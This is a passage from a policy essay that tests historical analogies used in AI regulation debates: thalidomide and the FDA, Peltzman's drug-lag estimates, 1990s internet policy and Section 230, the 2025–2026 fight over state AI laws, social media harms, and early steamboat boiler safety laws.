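Frances Kelsey worked under the Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act of 1938, which Congress had passed after a liquid medicine made with a poisonous solvent killed about a hundred people. Manufacturers had to give the FDA evidence that a new drug was safe, but not that it worked. The FDA had 60 days to object, which it could extend to 180. If it did nothing, the company could start selling the drug.

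Scientific American's *Was Thalidomide Safe?* wrongly states that Kelsey could refuse the drug only by proving it unsafe. The Act let the FDA refuse any drug whose maker had not adequately shown it to be safe, and the FDA's *Frances Oldham Kelsey* reports that she refused thalidomide because the evidence was inadequate.

Kelsey joined the agency in August 1960. WETA's *Frances Oldham Kelsey* (2026) quotes a memoir in which she recalled that thalidomide was the second application she received, and that her supervisors chose it for her because they expected a sleeping pill to be easy to review. The American company, Richardson-Merrell, wanted to start selling the drug before Christmas, the best season for sedatives.

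Kelsey first objected to the quality of the evidence, because the company had sent testimonials where she expected clinical data. Her husband, a pharmacologist at the National Institutes of Health, called one part of the application "an interesting collection of meaningless pseudoscientific jargon", according to UChicago Medicine's *How a courageous physician-scientist saved the U.S. from a birth-defects catastrophe*. He also noticed the strange claim that no dose of the drug could kill. Kelsey avoided the deadline by declaring the application incomplete, because each new submission restarted the 60 days.

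In February 1961 Kelsey saw a letter in the *British Medical Journal* from a doctor whose patients had developed painful nerve damage in their hands and feet after long use of thalidomide. On 25 May she wrote to the company that it had apparently known about the nerve damage and had not plainly disclosed it in its application. WTOP's *She stood between a dangerous drug and a generation of American babies* (2024) quotes her recollection that the company's representative found her letter "slightly libelous". She also asked for evidence that the drug was safe in pregnancy.

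Neither Kelsey nor anyone else at the FDA knew that the drug caused birth defects, but by insisting on better evidence she held it back for the 14 months it took others to find out. Widukind Lenz, a German paediatrician, asked mothers of deformed babies whether they had taken the drug, and about half said they had. He warned its manufacturer on 15 November 1961. William McBride, an obstetrician in Australia, had independently reached the same conclusion. Richardson-Merrell withdrew its application in March 1962.

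### The Americans who took it anyway

Thalidomide never went on sale in the United States, but thousands of Americans took it. The 1938 Act hardly regulated the testing of unapproved drugs on people. HuffPost's *When Mad Men Met a Sedative* reports, citing a book on the affair, that Richardson-Merrell gave 2,528,412 tablets to 1,267 doctors, who passed them on to some 20,000 patients. This was closer to a sales campaign than a trial, since the patients did not know they were part of a study and the company had told doctors they need not keep records.

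Tantibanchachai, in *US Regulatory Response to Thalidomide (1950-2000)*, writes that at least 207 of the patients were pregnant and 17 of them had deformed babies. Because the records were so poor, 17 is better treated as a minimum. *The True Story of Thalidomide in the US*, an account from an American survivors' group, disputes early official statements that no such babies had been born and says that as many as five million doses entered the country.

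The drug injured an estimated 10,000 babies in more than 40 countries, according to the Los Angeles Times (2015). WETA puts the German figure at more than 2,500, which allows a rough estimate of how many injuries Kelsey prevented. If the FDA had let the 60 days run out, thalidomide would have been on sale in America for about a year before Lenz's warning. It had been on sale in West Germany for about four years, and the United States had a little over three times as many people. At the average German rate, a year of sales would have injured about 2,000 American babies. The true number could easily have been half or double that, but the usual claim that she spared thousands is reasonable.

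The law alone did not save those children, since Canada also required companies to apply before selling a new drug and still let thalidomide through. Helen Taussig, a heart specialist at Johns Hopkins who investigated the disaster in Europe, was convinced that the American system would ordinarily have approved the drug too. The approval system gave Kelsey the power to refuse the drug, but a less stubborn reviewer might have approved it.

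### What Congress changed in 1962

Senator Estes Kefauver had been investigating the drug industry since 1959, mainly because of its prices. Witnesses at his hearings had said that companies made small changes to old drugs, patented them and advertised them with exaggerated claims. His bill was losing momentum until he told the press about thalidomide in July 1962. Congress passed the Kefauver-Harris Amendments that autumn.

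| | Under the 1938 Act | After the 1962 amendments |
|---|---|---|
| What the company had to show | The drug is safe | The drug is safe and does what the company claims |
| If the FDA did nothing | The company could start selling | The company had to wait |
| Tests on people | Hardly regulated | The company files a plan first, and the FDA can change or stop the test |
| Advertising to doctors | No approval needed | Only claims the FDA has accepted, with a summary of side effects |

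The rules on testing directly addressed what Richardson-Merrell had done, but the best-known change, requiring proof that a drug works, did not. Thalidomide was an effective sedative, so it might well have passed that test. It also turned out to have other uses, and in 1998 the FDA allowed its sale for a complication of leprosy, under strict precautions against pregnancy. Kefauver had wanted proof of effectiveness so that patients would not waste money, and the thalidomide scandal led Congress to adopt it.

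This limits what the Kelsey tale can prove. It supports a safety review before release by a reviewer who can insist on evidence, but America already had that. It also supports controls on testing, which America lacked. It does not support requiring proof of effectiveness, and it supports removing the deadline only in that Kelsey might have had an easier time without one.

### Peltzman's sums

The tale of the drug lag rests largely on *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation* (1973), in which the economist Sam Peltzman counted new chemical entities, meaning drugs with an active ingredient that nobody had sold before. American companies introduced an average of 41.5 a year from 1951 to 1962 and 16.1 a year from 1963 to 1970.

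To find out how many they would have introduced without the new law, he assumed that companies aim for a certain number of drugs on the market and close part of the gap each year:

new drugs this year = k × (drugs wanted − drugs already introduced)

He estimated the number wanted from how many prescriptions Americans had filled, and how much they had spent on doctors, about two years earlier. Figures for 1948 to 1962 gave a k of about 0.67, meaning that companies closed roughly two-thirds of the gap in a year. The formula explained 80 per cent of the variation in those 15 years. For the years after 1962, it predicted 41 new drugs a year, 25 more than were introduced, and Peltzman attributed the whole shortfall to the amendments.

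Fewer new drugs could still be a gain if the missing ones were useless. Peltzman therefore estimated consumer surplus, the difference between what buyers were willing to pay for a drug and what they paid. By his estimate, one year's new drugs produced a surplus of about $52 million a year before the law and $10 million after it. Losing the $42 million difference every year indefinitely is equivalent to losing $420 million at once, at an interest rate of 10 per cent.

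Peltzman then looked for the waste that the law was meant to prevent. If advertising had been fooling doctors and patients, new drugs would have lost market share as people learned which ones were bad, but the drugs introduced from 1960 to 1962 had 8.3 per cent of their markets after one year and 8.3 per cent after four. After adjusting for small changes in price and demand, he put the net loss at between $300 million and $400 million a year. Adding $50 million for weaker price competition, he concluded that the law worked like a tax of 5 to 10 per cent on Americans' spending on prescriptions. He thought that an arbitrary quota on new drugs would have done about as well.

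These are estimates of money, and the paper includes no count of deaths. Peltzman left drug safety to a longer study and wrote that his method was "inadequate when applied to unusually harmful or beneficial drugs". In the longer study he tried to weigh such drugs and concluded that they made the loss bigger. But the 1973 paper does not contain the evidence needed to show that the 1962 law killed people.

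### How much of the fall came from the law

The number of new drugs was already falling when Congress acted, from a peak of 63 in 1959 to 27 just before the amendments passed. A 1985 paper from the Cato Institute describes critics who compared 17 new drugs a year in the late 1960s with an average of 50 in 1955–60. The size of the decline depends heavily on the starting point chosen.

| Starting point | New drugs a year | Fall to Peltzman's 16.1 |
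|---|---|---|
| Peak year, 1959 | 63 | 74% |
| Average for 1955–60 | 50 | 68% |
| Average for 1951–62 | 41.5 | 61% |
| Low point just before the law | 27 | 40% |

Peltzman replied that his formula accounted for almost all of the earlier drop, which he saw as the downswing of a cycle, and predicted a recovery that never came. That is a fair answer if the formula is right, but it is based on only 15 years of data and leaves out the difficulty and cost of finding drugs. Grabowski, Vernon and Thomas point out in *Estimating the Effects of Regulation on Innovation* that Peltzman attributed to regulation everything his formula could not explain.

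There were other possible causes. Researchers may have used up the easier discoveries in the 1950s. Toxicology had advanced, so careful companies would have run more tests anyway. Thalidomide had also caused widespread fear. Stanley Lebergott, an economist, told a Senate committee that companies would have investigated fewer risky drugs even "if the entire FDA staff had gone fishing".

These causes should have affected other countries too, and the number of new drugs did fall in Britain, France and West Germany. Grabowski and his co-authors used Britain as a comparison because it had good drug companies and good doctors, had suffered directly from thalidomide, and did not require proof of effectiveness until 1971. They measured how many new drugs each country's industry discovered per dollar of research spending. Between 1960–61 and 1966–70, this fell to about a third in Britain and about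 a sixth in the United States.

If the British decline reflects every cause except American regulation, then regulation explains the rest of the American decline, which is roughly a halving. The more careful versions of this calculation imply that the 1962 law multiplied the cost of each new drug by 1.8 to 2.3, more than a third of the total increase. So regulation had a large effect, but Peltzman probably overstated it.

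A third is a low estimate, as Grabowski and colleagues intended. British companies developed drugs for the American market, so American rules raised their costs too, and Britain had introduced its own safety reviews in 1963. The British decline therefore seems to reflect regulation as well as bad luck in the laboratory. This puts the law's share of the American decline between about a third and all of it, which was Peltzman's estimate.

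### Which drugs were lost

The FDA first responded that the missing drugs did not matter. Its commissioner, Alexander Schmidt, said in 1974 that the number of truly important new drugs had stayed about the same for 22 years. But medical experts had no agreed list of important drugs, and most academics' lists showed a decline, as did an earlier one by the FDA. New drugs' share of prescription drug sales also fell, from 20 per cent at the end of 1957–61 for drugs introduced in that period to 5.5 per cent for those introduced in 1967–71. Sales are a crude measure of medical value, since a drug that cures a rare disease may sell very little.

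Peltzman's evidence on drug quality is less one-sided than his conclusion. He classified new drugs using the American Medical Association's evaluations. Of the 80 from 1960–62, 16 (20 per cent) were unproven, worse than an alternative, or no better than a cheaper one, compared with nine of the 94 from 1964–70 (just under 10 per cent). Peltzman did not count this as an improvement because a difference that large would arise by chance about 7 per cent of the time, and researchers usually want less than 5.

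Peltzman also left out most new products. Before 1962, companies had been introducing about 300 drugs a year besides the new chemical entities, mostly combinations of existing drugs. After 1962 the number fell below 100. The same medical experts were very critical of combinations. Peltzman assumed that consumers had gained nothing from these products before the law, and acknowledged that they might have been better off without them.

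The evidence that delay killed people comes mainly from individual drugs. *An FDA for AI Would Make America Less Safe* uses propranolol, the first widely used beta blocker, which the FDA approved in 1968, three years after it became available in Europe. The FDA took years longer to approve it for high blood pressure, and the essay cites estimates that delays to beta blockers cost thousands of lives a year. A drug sold elsewhere makes a better comparison than a formula does. But once propranolol was on the American market, doctors could legally prescribe it for other conditions, though the company could not advertise those uses. Much of the evidence that beta blockers prevent deaths after a heart attack came from large controlled trials around 1980, the kind of proof the 1962 law demanded. Britain's earlier access to beta blockers also exposed patients to practolol, which the FDA had never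 approved. Its maker withdrew it from general use in 1975 after it damaged patients' eyes.

### Faster reviews

The lag was partly due to slower approvals. The average time from application to FDA approval rose from seven months in 1962 to 27 months after 1967, according to Grabowski and colleagues, who call the data crude. Policy-makers were slow to respond, and Seidman, a political scientist writing in 1977, described their reception of the economists' studies as "exceedingly chilly".

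Pressure from patients had more effect. In 1988 more than a thousand people, many of them with AIDS, protested outside the FDA's headquarters for access to experimental treatments. In 1992 Congress let the agency charge drug companies fees to pay for reviewers, in return for review deadlines. Over the following decade the typical review time fell from about two years to about one, and American patients now often get new drugs before Europeans do. The number of new drugs has recovered too. The FDA approved 50 in 2024 and 46 in 2025, more than Peltzman's average for the 1950s, though the industry now spends much more on research and the modern count includes products that his did not.

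Throughout this period, companies still had to prove that their drugs worked, so that requirement did not by itself make long queues inevitable. The Covid-19 vaccines are the extreme case, since manufacturers tested them on tens of thousands of people and still received authorization within a year. *Peltzman Revisited*, an economic study of recent FDA policy, estimates that this speed brought unprecedented benefits. This supports the complaint about delay, but also suggests that money and urgency can remove much of the delay without abolishing drug approval.

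### How both tales can be true

Kelsey kept a dangerous drug off the market under the 1938 Act, and the 1962 amendments made developing good drugs slower and more expensive. The two tales concern different rules, so a person can consistently praise the 1938 Act and want to repeal much of the 1962 amendments.

They also share a cause. A reviewer who refuses to approve anything until the evidence is good will sometimes block a harmful drug like thalidomide and sometimes a useful one like propranolol, and cannot know in advance which kind it is blocking. Whether this caution is worthwhile depends on how often new products are disastrous and how much good the others do. The estimate above, of about 2,000 injured babies, covers one avoided disaster. Judging whether the system as a whole has saved lives would require several such estimates, and much better estimates of the deaths from delay.

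Advocates of an FDA for AI often draw on the wrong drug law. Hinton is worried about safety, but most of the billion dollars he mentions is spent on failed drugs and on the large trials that show whether a drug works. Developing a drug cost $1.2 million in 1962 and, by Cato's figure, an estimated $24 million by 1976. Hassett's phrase "proven safe" is closer to the 1938 Act. Carpenter (2024) warns in *Approval Regulation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence* that even a system that ties permission to experiments would fit the most advanced AI badly if governments applied it simplistically.

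The 1938 Act also addressed Sacks's complaint about speed, since a drug could go on sale unless the FDA objected in time. The federal framework of June 2026 gives the government up to 30 days with a new model, half the 60 days Kelsey had at first. At the end of those 60 days, she knew only that the company's evidence was poor. She learned of the nerve damage five months after the application and of the birth defects after 14 months. She could hold off approval until then because the law let her suspend the deadline when evidence was missing.

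## The lightly regulated internet of the 1990s

People who reject drug approval as a model for AI often prefer the internet of the 1990s. They say that Congress and the Clinton administration left the new network alone, and American companies came to dominate it. Their opponents say that the same restraint let social media companies harm children for years, and that governments should not repeat that mistake with AI. Politicians told both tales during a fight that began in 2025 over whether Congress should stop the states from regulating AI.

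### The fight over state AI laws

Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, told the first tale at a hearing on 8 May 2025. According to Lima-Strong's *Transcript* (2025), he said that Washington had adopted an "intentionally and decisively light touch" style of regulation. He said Congress had deregulated telecommunications in 1996 and blocked internet taxes for ten years from 1998, while Europe wrote heavy-handed rules. The American and European economies were about the same size in 1993, Cruz said, and America's was now more than 50 per cent larger, almost entirely because of tech and shale. In Fox Business' *China winning AI race would be 'catastrophic,' says Ted Cruz*, he attributed America's lead on the internet directly to these decisions.

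Sam Altman, a witness at the hearing, agreed that what happened with the internet should happen again. He said it would be "disastrous" to require developers to have their systems vetted before release, although two years earlier he had welcomed regulation. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, published *U.S. Chamber Applauds Sen. Cruz for Light-Touch Approach to AI Regulation* (2025) the same day.

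Two weeks later the House passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most of their AI laws for ten years. Under the Senate's version, a state that kept enforcing its laws could lose its share of $42 billion in broadband grants. Seventeen Republican governors and 40 state attorneys general objected, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Senate Strikes AI Moratorium from Budget Reconciliation Bill in Overwhelming 99-1 Vote*.

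Cruz then agreed on a five-year version of the ban with Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican. Maria Cantwell, the committee's senior Democrat, used the second tale against it, calling the deal "Section 230 on steroids", after the 1996 law that shields websites from lawsuits over what their users post (Senate Commerce Committee's *Ranking Member Cantwell Says Blackburn-Cruz AI Moratorium Amendment Does Nothing*). Blackburn abandoned the compromise within a day. She told the Senate, "This body has proven it cannot legislate on emerging technology" (IAPP's *US Senate abandons proposed state AI law as compromise falls through*). On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban, with Cruz voting for removal, and President Trump signed the bill without it three days later (Inside Privacy's *Senate Nixes State AI Enforcement Moratorium for Now*).

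Supporters of a ban on state AI laws tried again that winter to pass one through a defence bill, and failed (Bloomberg Government's *Tech Industry Drive to Block State AI Laws Hits Wall in Congress* (2025)). Trump signed an executive order on the subject on 11 December 2025, and in March 2026 he asked Congress for a federal framework that would override state laws (Bloomberg Government's *Trump AI Playbook Tests Congress’ Appetite for Bipartisan Action* (2026)). In June, a Republican and a Democrat in the House proposed overriding state laws for three years (Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026)).

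By September, Senate negotiators were offering more in exchange. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that their draft would override the states but also put a duty of care on AI companies and let the federal government block unsafe models. This was very different from the policy Cruz had praised 16 months earlier.

### What Washington did

The American government paid for the early internet. The Defense Department funded the research behind its basic protocols and the first networks to use them. In the 1980s the National Science Foundation ran the main backbone network. It told its regional networks to look for commercial customers and encouraged companies to build their own long-distance networks. In 1995 it stopped funding the backbone, and private firms took over. Vermeer describes the government as the funder and a key early customer of a risky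 technology.

The first tale is right that officials left the technical decisions to engineers, who circulated proposals openly and agreed on standards among themselves. The engineers' standards body once even refused a government request to make lawful wiretapping easier.

The tale of a lightly regulated internet is much less accurate about telephone lines, which nearly everyone used to get online. From 1980 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates telephone companies, distinguished plain transmission from services that process information. It left information services alone but required the largest telephone companies to sell transmission to independent providers on the same terms as they gave their own services. In 1983 it also exempted the independent providers from the per-minute fees that long-distance companies paid. An internet provider could therefore rent ordinary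 business lines at a flat rate, and most Americans could stay online for hours for the price of a local call. In much of Europe, telephone companies charged for local calls by the minute.

The United States had several thousand internet providers by the late 1990s. They had few rules to follow because the FCC strictly regulated the companies whose lines they used.

Even the Telecommunications Act of 1996, which Cruz describes as deregulation, required local telephone companies to lease parts of their networks to rivals. AEI's *Regulating Complex and Uncertain AI Technologies* (2025) argues that similar rules in the European Union later deterred investment in rival fibre and cable networks, and that the United States avoided this problem because cable operators were already competing. That is a reasonable criticism of forced sharing in the broadband era, but the dial-up boom of the 1990s took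 place on lines that telephone companies had to share.

| Year | What the government did | Lighter or heavier for internet companies |
|---|---|---|
| 1980–83 | FCC opens telephone lines to independent providers | Lighter, through heavier rules for telephone companies |
| 1996 | Communications Decency Act | Both: crimes for indecent material, struck down by the Supreme Court in 1997, and Section 230, which survived |
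| 1997 | Framework for Global Electronic Commerce | Lighter, but only a statement of policy |
| 1998 | Internet Tax Freedom Act | Lighter |
| 1998 | Digital Millennium Copyright Act | Both: hosts avoid liability if they remove material when copyright owners complain |
| 1998 | Children's Online Privacy Protection Act | Heavier: parents must consent before sites collect data from children under 13 |
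| Until 2000 | Export controls on strong encryption | Heavier |

Cruz's version contains some smaller errors. In the Senate Commerce Committee's *We Must Do Both*, he says that Clinton "signed into law an executive order" on light-touch regulation. In fact, Clinton issued a policy paper in July 1997, the Framework for Global Electronic Commerce, along with a memorandum telling agencies to follow it. Lawfare notes that Cruz and former senator Phil Gramm praised the framework's principle that "The private sector should lead" in a 2024 article. Cruz also proposed a "sandbox" in which AI companies could ask regulators to waive or change existing rules, and said he had modelled it on the Clinton years. But IAPP's *US Senate hearing gives a preview of AI on Cruz control* points out that the internet of the 1990s never had an explicit sandbox.

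The tax moratorium was first set to last three years, not ten, though Congress kept renewing it and made it permanent in 2016. It covered taxes on internet access and taxes that singled out online commerce, not taxes on goods sold online, as The Spectator Australia says in an article that argues 1990s policy was too light. Online shops often avoided collecting sales tax because of a 1992 Supreme Court ruling that also protected mail-order firms. The magazine may still be right that Amazon would have flourished without favours. Amazon opened three years before Congress passed the moratorium, so the law cannot explain how it started.

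Digital Liberty's *Senator Cruz Leads on AI* recommends the tax moratorium as a model for AI because Congress kept renewing the temporary measure until "everyone was used to it". But the moratorium barred only a few kinds of tax and left states free to apply their consumer protection laws to online firms. A ban on state AI laws would have restricted states much more.

### Encryption exports

The decade's best evidence against regulation is the export controls on encryption, which seldom come up in the first tale and which Cruz left out of his opening statement. For about twenty years the government treated strong encryption as a munition. Companies could not sell it abroad without a security review, which products generally failed unless they gave the authorities a way to unlock messages. Clinton did sign an executive order on encryption in 1996, but it kept the controls and moved commercial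 encryption from the State Department to the Commerce Department.

Vermeer finds that the policy worked for a time. The National Security Agency, which intercepts foreign communications, first alienated researchers by warning that an academic conference would break the arms rules. In 1979 it discussed the issue openly with universities, and they agreed on limits to security reviews. The agreement broke down as banks and online shops came to need encryption but were excluded from the decisions.

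By the 1990s the export controls on encryption were costing American software companies sales, and the foreign users the government most worried about could get strong encryption anyway. Engineers also built deliberately weak "export-grade" options into their standards, and some of these were still causing security holes in 2023. The National Academies, which advise the government on science, concluded in 1996 that the advantages of wider encryption outweighed the disadvantages, and officials dropped most of the controls within a few years.

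This example supports Cruz's general preference for light rules better than the ones he chose. It also gives his opponents reason to be cautious about trying to control something that people can copy. But it shows that Washington did not leave the internet alone.

### The shield for websites

Section 230 was a response to two court rulings that together penalised online services for moderating. In 1991 a federal court treated CompuServe, which did not review users' posts, like a bookshop, which is liable for a libel only if it knew or should have known about it. In 1995, after the brokerage firm Stratton Oakmont sued over a user's accusation of fraud, a New York court treated CompuServe's rival Prodigy like a newspaper, which is liable for everything it prints, because Prodigy removed some posts.

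Congress responded with two protections. One lets a site remove material in good faith without being sued for it. The other bars anyone from treating a site as the publisher of what somebody else posted. The second has exceptions, including federal crimes and copyright.

The courts read the second protection broadly. After the Oklahoma City bombing of 1995, someone posted advertisements on America Online for T-shirts joking about the attack and listed Kenneth Zeran's phone number. Zeran received many abusive calls and death threats, and asked the company to take the posts down. In 1997 a federal appeals court ruled that America Online was immune from liability for the posts even after he had reported them.

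Brad Carson runs Americans for Responsible Innovation, a group that campaigns for AI safety rules. In *Testimony of Brad R. Carson* (2026), he told Cruz's committee that critics of Section 230 fall into two camps. Some think the second protection was unnecessary, because courts could have worked out fair rules case by case. Others think the law was defensible until the Zeran ruling. Both camps accept that protecting moderation was reasonable.

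Carson calls Section 230 a "meta-law", one that settles who may govern an industry before anyone knows what the industry will become. In 1996 only 7 per cent of Americans had internet access, and Facebook launched eight years later. He argues that the law's liability shield kept courts from developing rules about real harms and then proved almost impossible to change. He thinks a federal ban on state AI laws, with no federal rules in their place, would repeat the error. His group had signed a letter to the Senate making the same argument a month earlier (Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026)).

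The parallel is closer than the one with the tax moratorium, but Carson overstates it. The House's 2025 ban exempted laws that apply equally to AI and other products, so some ordinary lawsuits would probably have survived. Congress has also changed Section 230. In 2018 it removed protection for sites that knowingly assist sex trafficking. Carson thinks Section 230 as written does not protect a company from lawsuits over what its chatbot writes, because the company's model produces the words. He still wants Congress to say so before a court decides otherwise.

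### Did light rules make America win?

Cruz says Europe chose a "prior approval" approach that killed its tech industry. But the EU's directive on electronic commerce, adopted in 2000, forbade member states to make online services get authorisation before they opened. It also protected hosts from liability for users' illegal material if they removed it quickly once they knew about it, and it banned any general duty to monitor users.

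Europe's liability protection for hosts is weaker than Section 230, because a host loses it if it knows about illegal content and doesn't remove it. But American hosts have worked under a similar rule for copyright since 1998, and YouTube grew under that rule. Companies have had to deal with wrongful complaints and lawsuits as a result, but they have still been able to operate.

Europe did regulate some things more tightly. A 1995 directive restricted the use of personal data, and most member states kept telephone monopolies until 1998. Those monopolies may have slowed the European internet more than any rule about websites did, although the American advantage on telephone lines came from a strict regulator. Many of the European laws that American companies complain about most, such as the General Data Protection Regulation, which took effect in 2018, came long after Google and Amazon had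 become dominant. These laws may have helped to keep European firms behind, but they can't have caused them to fall behind in the first place.

Cruz's comparison of the two economies is roughly correct at market exchange rates, but it is weak evidence about the effects of internet policy. At those rates, the countries now in the EU had a larger combined economy than the United States as late as 2008, after more than a decade of the policies he credits. Between 1993 and 2024, the population grew by about 31 per cent in the United States and 6 per cent in the EU. Even if output per head had grown equally fast in both, the American economy would have grown by almost a quarter relative to the EU's (1.31 ÷ 1.06 ≈ 1.24). Cruz also credits shale, which is unrelated to internet regulation.

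Several other causes could explain why the big internet companies were American:

- American venture capital funds invested around $100 billion in 2000, several times as much as European ones. They had grown quickly after 1979, when the government let pension funds put money into them.
- An American start-up could reach some 270 million people in one language and one currency. The EU of the time had 15 members and 11 official languages.
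- American companies already led in chips, software and networking equipment, partly thanks to decades of military orders.

The English language cannot fully explain the success of American internet companies, since Britain shares it and has no company comparable to Google. China suggests that market size matters a great deal. It began requiring licences for commercial websites in 2000 and censors them heavily, yet it produced Alibaba and Tencent. China shows that giant internet companies can grow without light regulation, but it is not evidence in favour of licensing, because its government also blocked many foreign competitors.

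The law professor Anupam Chander made the best scholarly case for the first tale in 2014, arguing that American liability law gave Silicon Valley its advantage over Europe and Asia. His argument is most convincing for companies such as Facebook and Yelp, which depend on what users post. It explains less about Amazon when it was a bookshop, or about makers of networking equipment. Light rules for websites probably helped, but nobody has measured by how much, and a European-style liability shield might have been enough.

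### What people knew about social media

In the second tale, social media is a *missed warning*, a danger that people knew about or suspected early but regulated late. In ABC News' *A reckoning on social media addiction came late for many kids* (2026), Dana Suskind, a professor at the University of Chicago, hopes society will not "sleepwalk into this next tech revolution". In *AI Chatbots Need the Guardrails Social Media Never Got*, Belli (2026) draws lessons for chatbots from his time at Twitter, where he helped found a machine learning ethics team.

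Social media companies did not exist in 1996, so nobody missed a warning about them then. Public alarm about teenagers and smartphones grew from about 2017. By 2019 Instagram's researchers were telling colleagues that the app made body image worse for one in three teenage girls. The public learned this in 2021, when a former employee, Frances Haugen, leaked the research. Meta, which owns Instagram, replied that the figure covered only girls who already had such worries. It introduced restricted accounts for teenagers in 2024, 12 years after buying the app. The warning was therefore missed in the late 2010s and after, and the light regulation of the 1990s is to blame only to the extent that it limited what later lawmakers could do.

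Congress had several remedies that did not require abolishing Section 230. It could have raised the age limit in the 1998 children's privacy law, which Edward Markey, one of the law's sponsors, had wanted to set at 16. It could have passed a general privacy law. Belli points to another gap, which is that companies let outside researchers see internal data in the late 2010s, but no American law obliged them to, so they could stop whenever they liked. Facebook suspended the accounts of researchers studying its political advertising in 2021. In 2024 the Senate voted 91 to 3 for a bill that would have given platforms a duty of care towards children, but the House never voted on it.

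Section 230 kept many families out of court, but not all of them. In March 2026 a Los Angeles jury found Meta and Google negligent and ordered them to pay $6 million to a young woman known as KGM. According to Michigan Public's *Jury orders Meta and Google to pay woman $6 million* (2026), her lawyers got around Section 230 by attacking the design of the apps, such as endless scrolling and constant notifications, rather than anything users had posted. In August Meta agreed to pay up to $18 billion over ten years to settle claims by 48 states, and to add default time limits for young users (Ortutay, Chan and Huamani, *Meta Reaches $18B Settlement With States*).

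Evidence from Europe also counts against the second tale. Hosts there lost their protection once they knew about illegal material, which is close to the rule Carson's second camp would have preferred, but European teenagers got the same Instagram at the same time. Most of the alleged harm comes from lawful posts and platform design, which a narrower Section 230 would not have affected.

Researchers still disagree about how much digital technology harms young people. Amy Orben and Andrew Przybylski found in 2019, using surveys of more than 350,000 adolescents, that digital technology use explained at most 0.4 per cent of the variation in their well-being. This correlation of about 0.06 cannot show which caused which. In 2022, Luca Braghieri, Ro'ee Levy and Alexey Makarin tested cause better by using the fact that Facebook reached American colleges at different times between 2004 and 2006.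 Students' mental health worsened by about 0.085 standard deviations on average after Facebook arrived.

An average that small could mean that almost everyone felt slightly worse, or that one student in twelve got worse by a full standard deviation, a serious decline, while the others were unaffected. The two cases call for different laws, and the average doesn't show which one occurred. The study also covers an early Facebook without endless scrolling or autoplaying videos, the features at issue in Los Angeles. The courts have not settled the matter either, since the jury decided only one woman's case and Meta's settlement ended the states' trial a week after it began.

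## How the familiar tales were chosen, and the ones left out

Both sides of the argument over AI can cite the internet of the 1990s because each tells a different part of its history. Each side also chooses the tales that suit it from the full set of seven. Opponents of regulation talk about the red flag and the reactors that utilities never built, while supporters talk about thalidomide and early air crashes. Even if all seven tales were accurate, they wouldn't show how often early rules help and how often they do harm, because people remember these cases for being striking.

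### Why some cases become tales

When a new technology alarms people, the danger may or may not be real, and governments may or may not act early, which gives four kinds of cases.

| | The danger was real | The danger was small or absent |
|---|---|---|
| Governments acted early | Thalidomide in the United States | Gene splicing, for the most part |
| Governments acted late or never | Thalidomide in West Germany, asbestos | Coffee as a cause of pancreatic cancer |

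Few people retell the story of how researchers once linked coffee to pancreatic cancer, governments did nothing, and the fear faded. Successful rules are nearly as easy to forget, because the accidents they prevent never happen. Frances Kelsey, who kept thalidomide off the American market, is an exception because the drug injured thousands of children abroad, so Americans could see what she had prevented.

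People remember the red flag because it is easy to picture and sounds absurd. The speed limit of 4 miles an hour is a duller story, but in England it lasted 18 years longer than the flag and restricted drivers far more.

Electrical wiring rules are a good example of ordinary regulation that never became a familiar tale. *The 'Old AI'* (Clarke and Cooke, 2022) describes how New York's fire insurers published installation rules in 1881 and charged less to insure buildings that followed them. Underwriters Laboratories, a testing organisation, began listing approved fittings in 1898. People are more likely to have heard how Thomas Edison used electrocutions to argue against his competitors' alternating current. Clarke and Cooke warn that they are not historians, and they give no figures for fires, so it is plausible but unproven that the rules reduced them.

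Products that companies withdraw without a rule requiring it are even harder to remember. Richardson-Merrell, which had tried to sell thalidomide in America, also sold Bendectin, a pill for morning sickness. The company's successor withdrew it in 1983 because of lawsuits over birth defects, although large studies found no link. No regulator had banned this useful medicine, but American women could not buy it until the FDA approved the same combination of ingredients again in 2013.

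Each side thinks the harms it worries about are the hidden ones. Chisholm says nobody can identify the patients whom a delayed drug would have saved. The European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings*, a 2001 collection of case studies, argues the opposite, that people can easily see what prevention costs, while the harm from failing to act is spread out and slow to appear. Each is right about some cases. Doctors noticed thalidomide's harm because the deformities were unusual and appeared within months. Asbestos can take decades to cause cancer, which hid the harm from acting late.

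### Steamboat boilers

The first federal safety law in the United States dealt with steamboat boilers, which sometimes burst and killed dozens of people at once. In 1830 an explosion on the *Helen McGregor* near Memphis killed about 60. Congress passed no law in response, but the Treasury paid the Franklin Institute in Philadelphia to investigate. Historians consider this the first federal grant for scientific research. The institute blew up test boilers in a quarry and showed that a boiler could burst without any sudden rise in pressure.

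Alabama required steamboat inspections from 1826, and several other states followed. Invention & Technology's *The Future Of An Explosion* calls these laws virtually ineffective because each applied only within its own state. Congress finally acted after the *Moselle* exploded at Cincinnati in April 1838, killing about 150 people.

The 1838 law told federal judges to appoint boiler inspectors but did not define a safe boiler. The inspectors' only pay for the work was the $5 that owners gave them for each inspection, so they had little reason to be strict. The law also barred anyone with a financial interest in making boilers from being an inspector, which, as Lindsey notes in *Boiler Wrecks, Tainted Meat, and Other Red Flags*, ruled out many of the people who understood them. If a boiler exploded, courts were to presume that the owner had been negligent. But few victims sued, partly because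 many owners had no money to pay them.

In 1852 Congress required a proper test, in which inspectors filled each boiler with water once a year and raised the pressure to one and a half times its working level. Working pressure could not exceed 110 pounds per square inch. Inspectors also licensed engineers and pilots, and boats had to carry a safety valve in a locked case so the crew could not tamper with it. According to Stein's *Steamboat Regulatory Documents* (1992), nine supervising inspectors oversaw the system. Owners on the Mississippi and its tributaries had wanted a new system, partly so that the government would pay for inspections. A third law, in 1871, put all inspectors under one national authority and let them limit the number of passengers.

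*Bursting Boilers and the Federal Power Redux* (Langlois, Denault and Kimenyi, 1994) uses yearly estimates of explosions, deaths and travel on the western rivers to test whether the first two laws worked. It measures travel in person-miles, each of which is one passenger or crew member carried one mile. Multiplying its death rates by its travel estimates gives these totals.

| Period | Law in force | Deaths from boiler explosions | Deaths a year | Deaths per billion person-miles |
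|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1825–1838 | State laws only, until July 1838 | about 940 | 67 | 265 |
| 1839–1852 | 1838 Act | about 1,560 | 111 | 92 |
| 1853–1860 | 1852 Act | about 580 | 72 | 28 |

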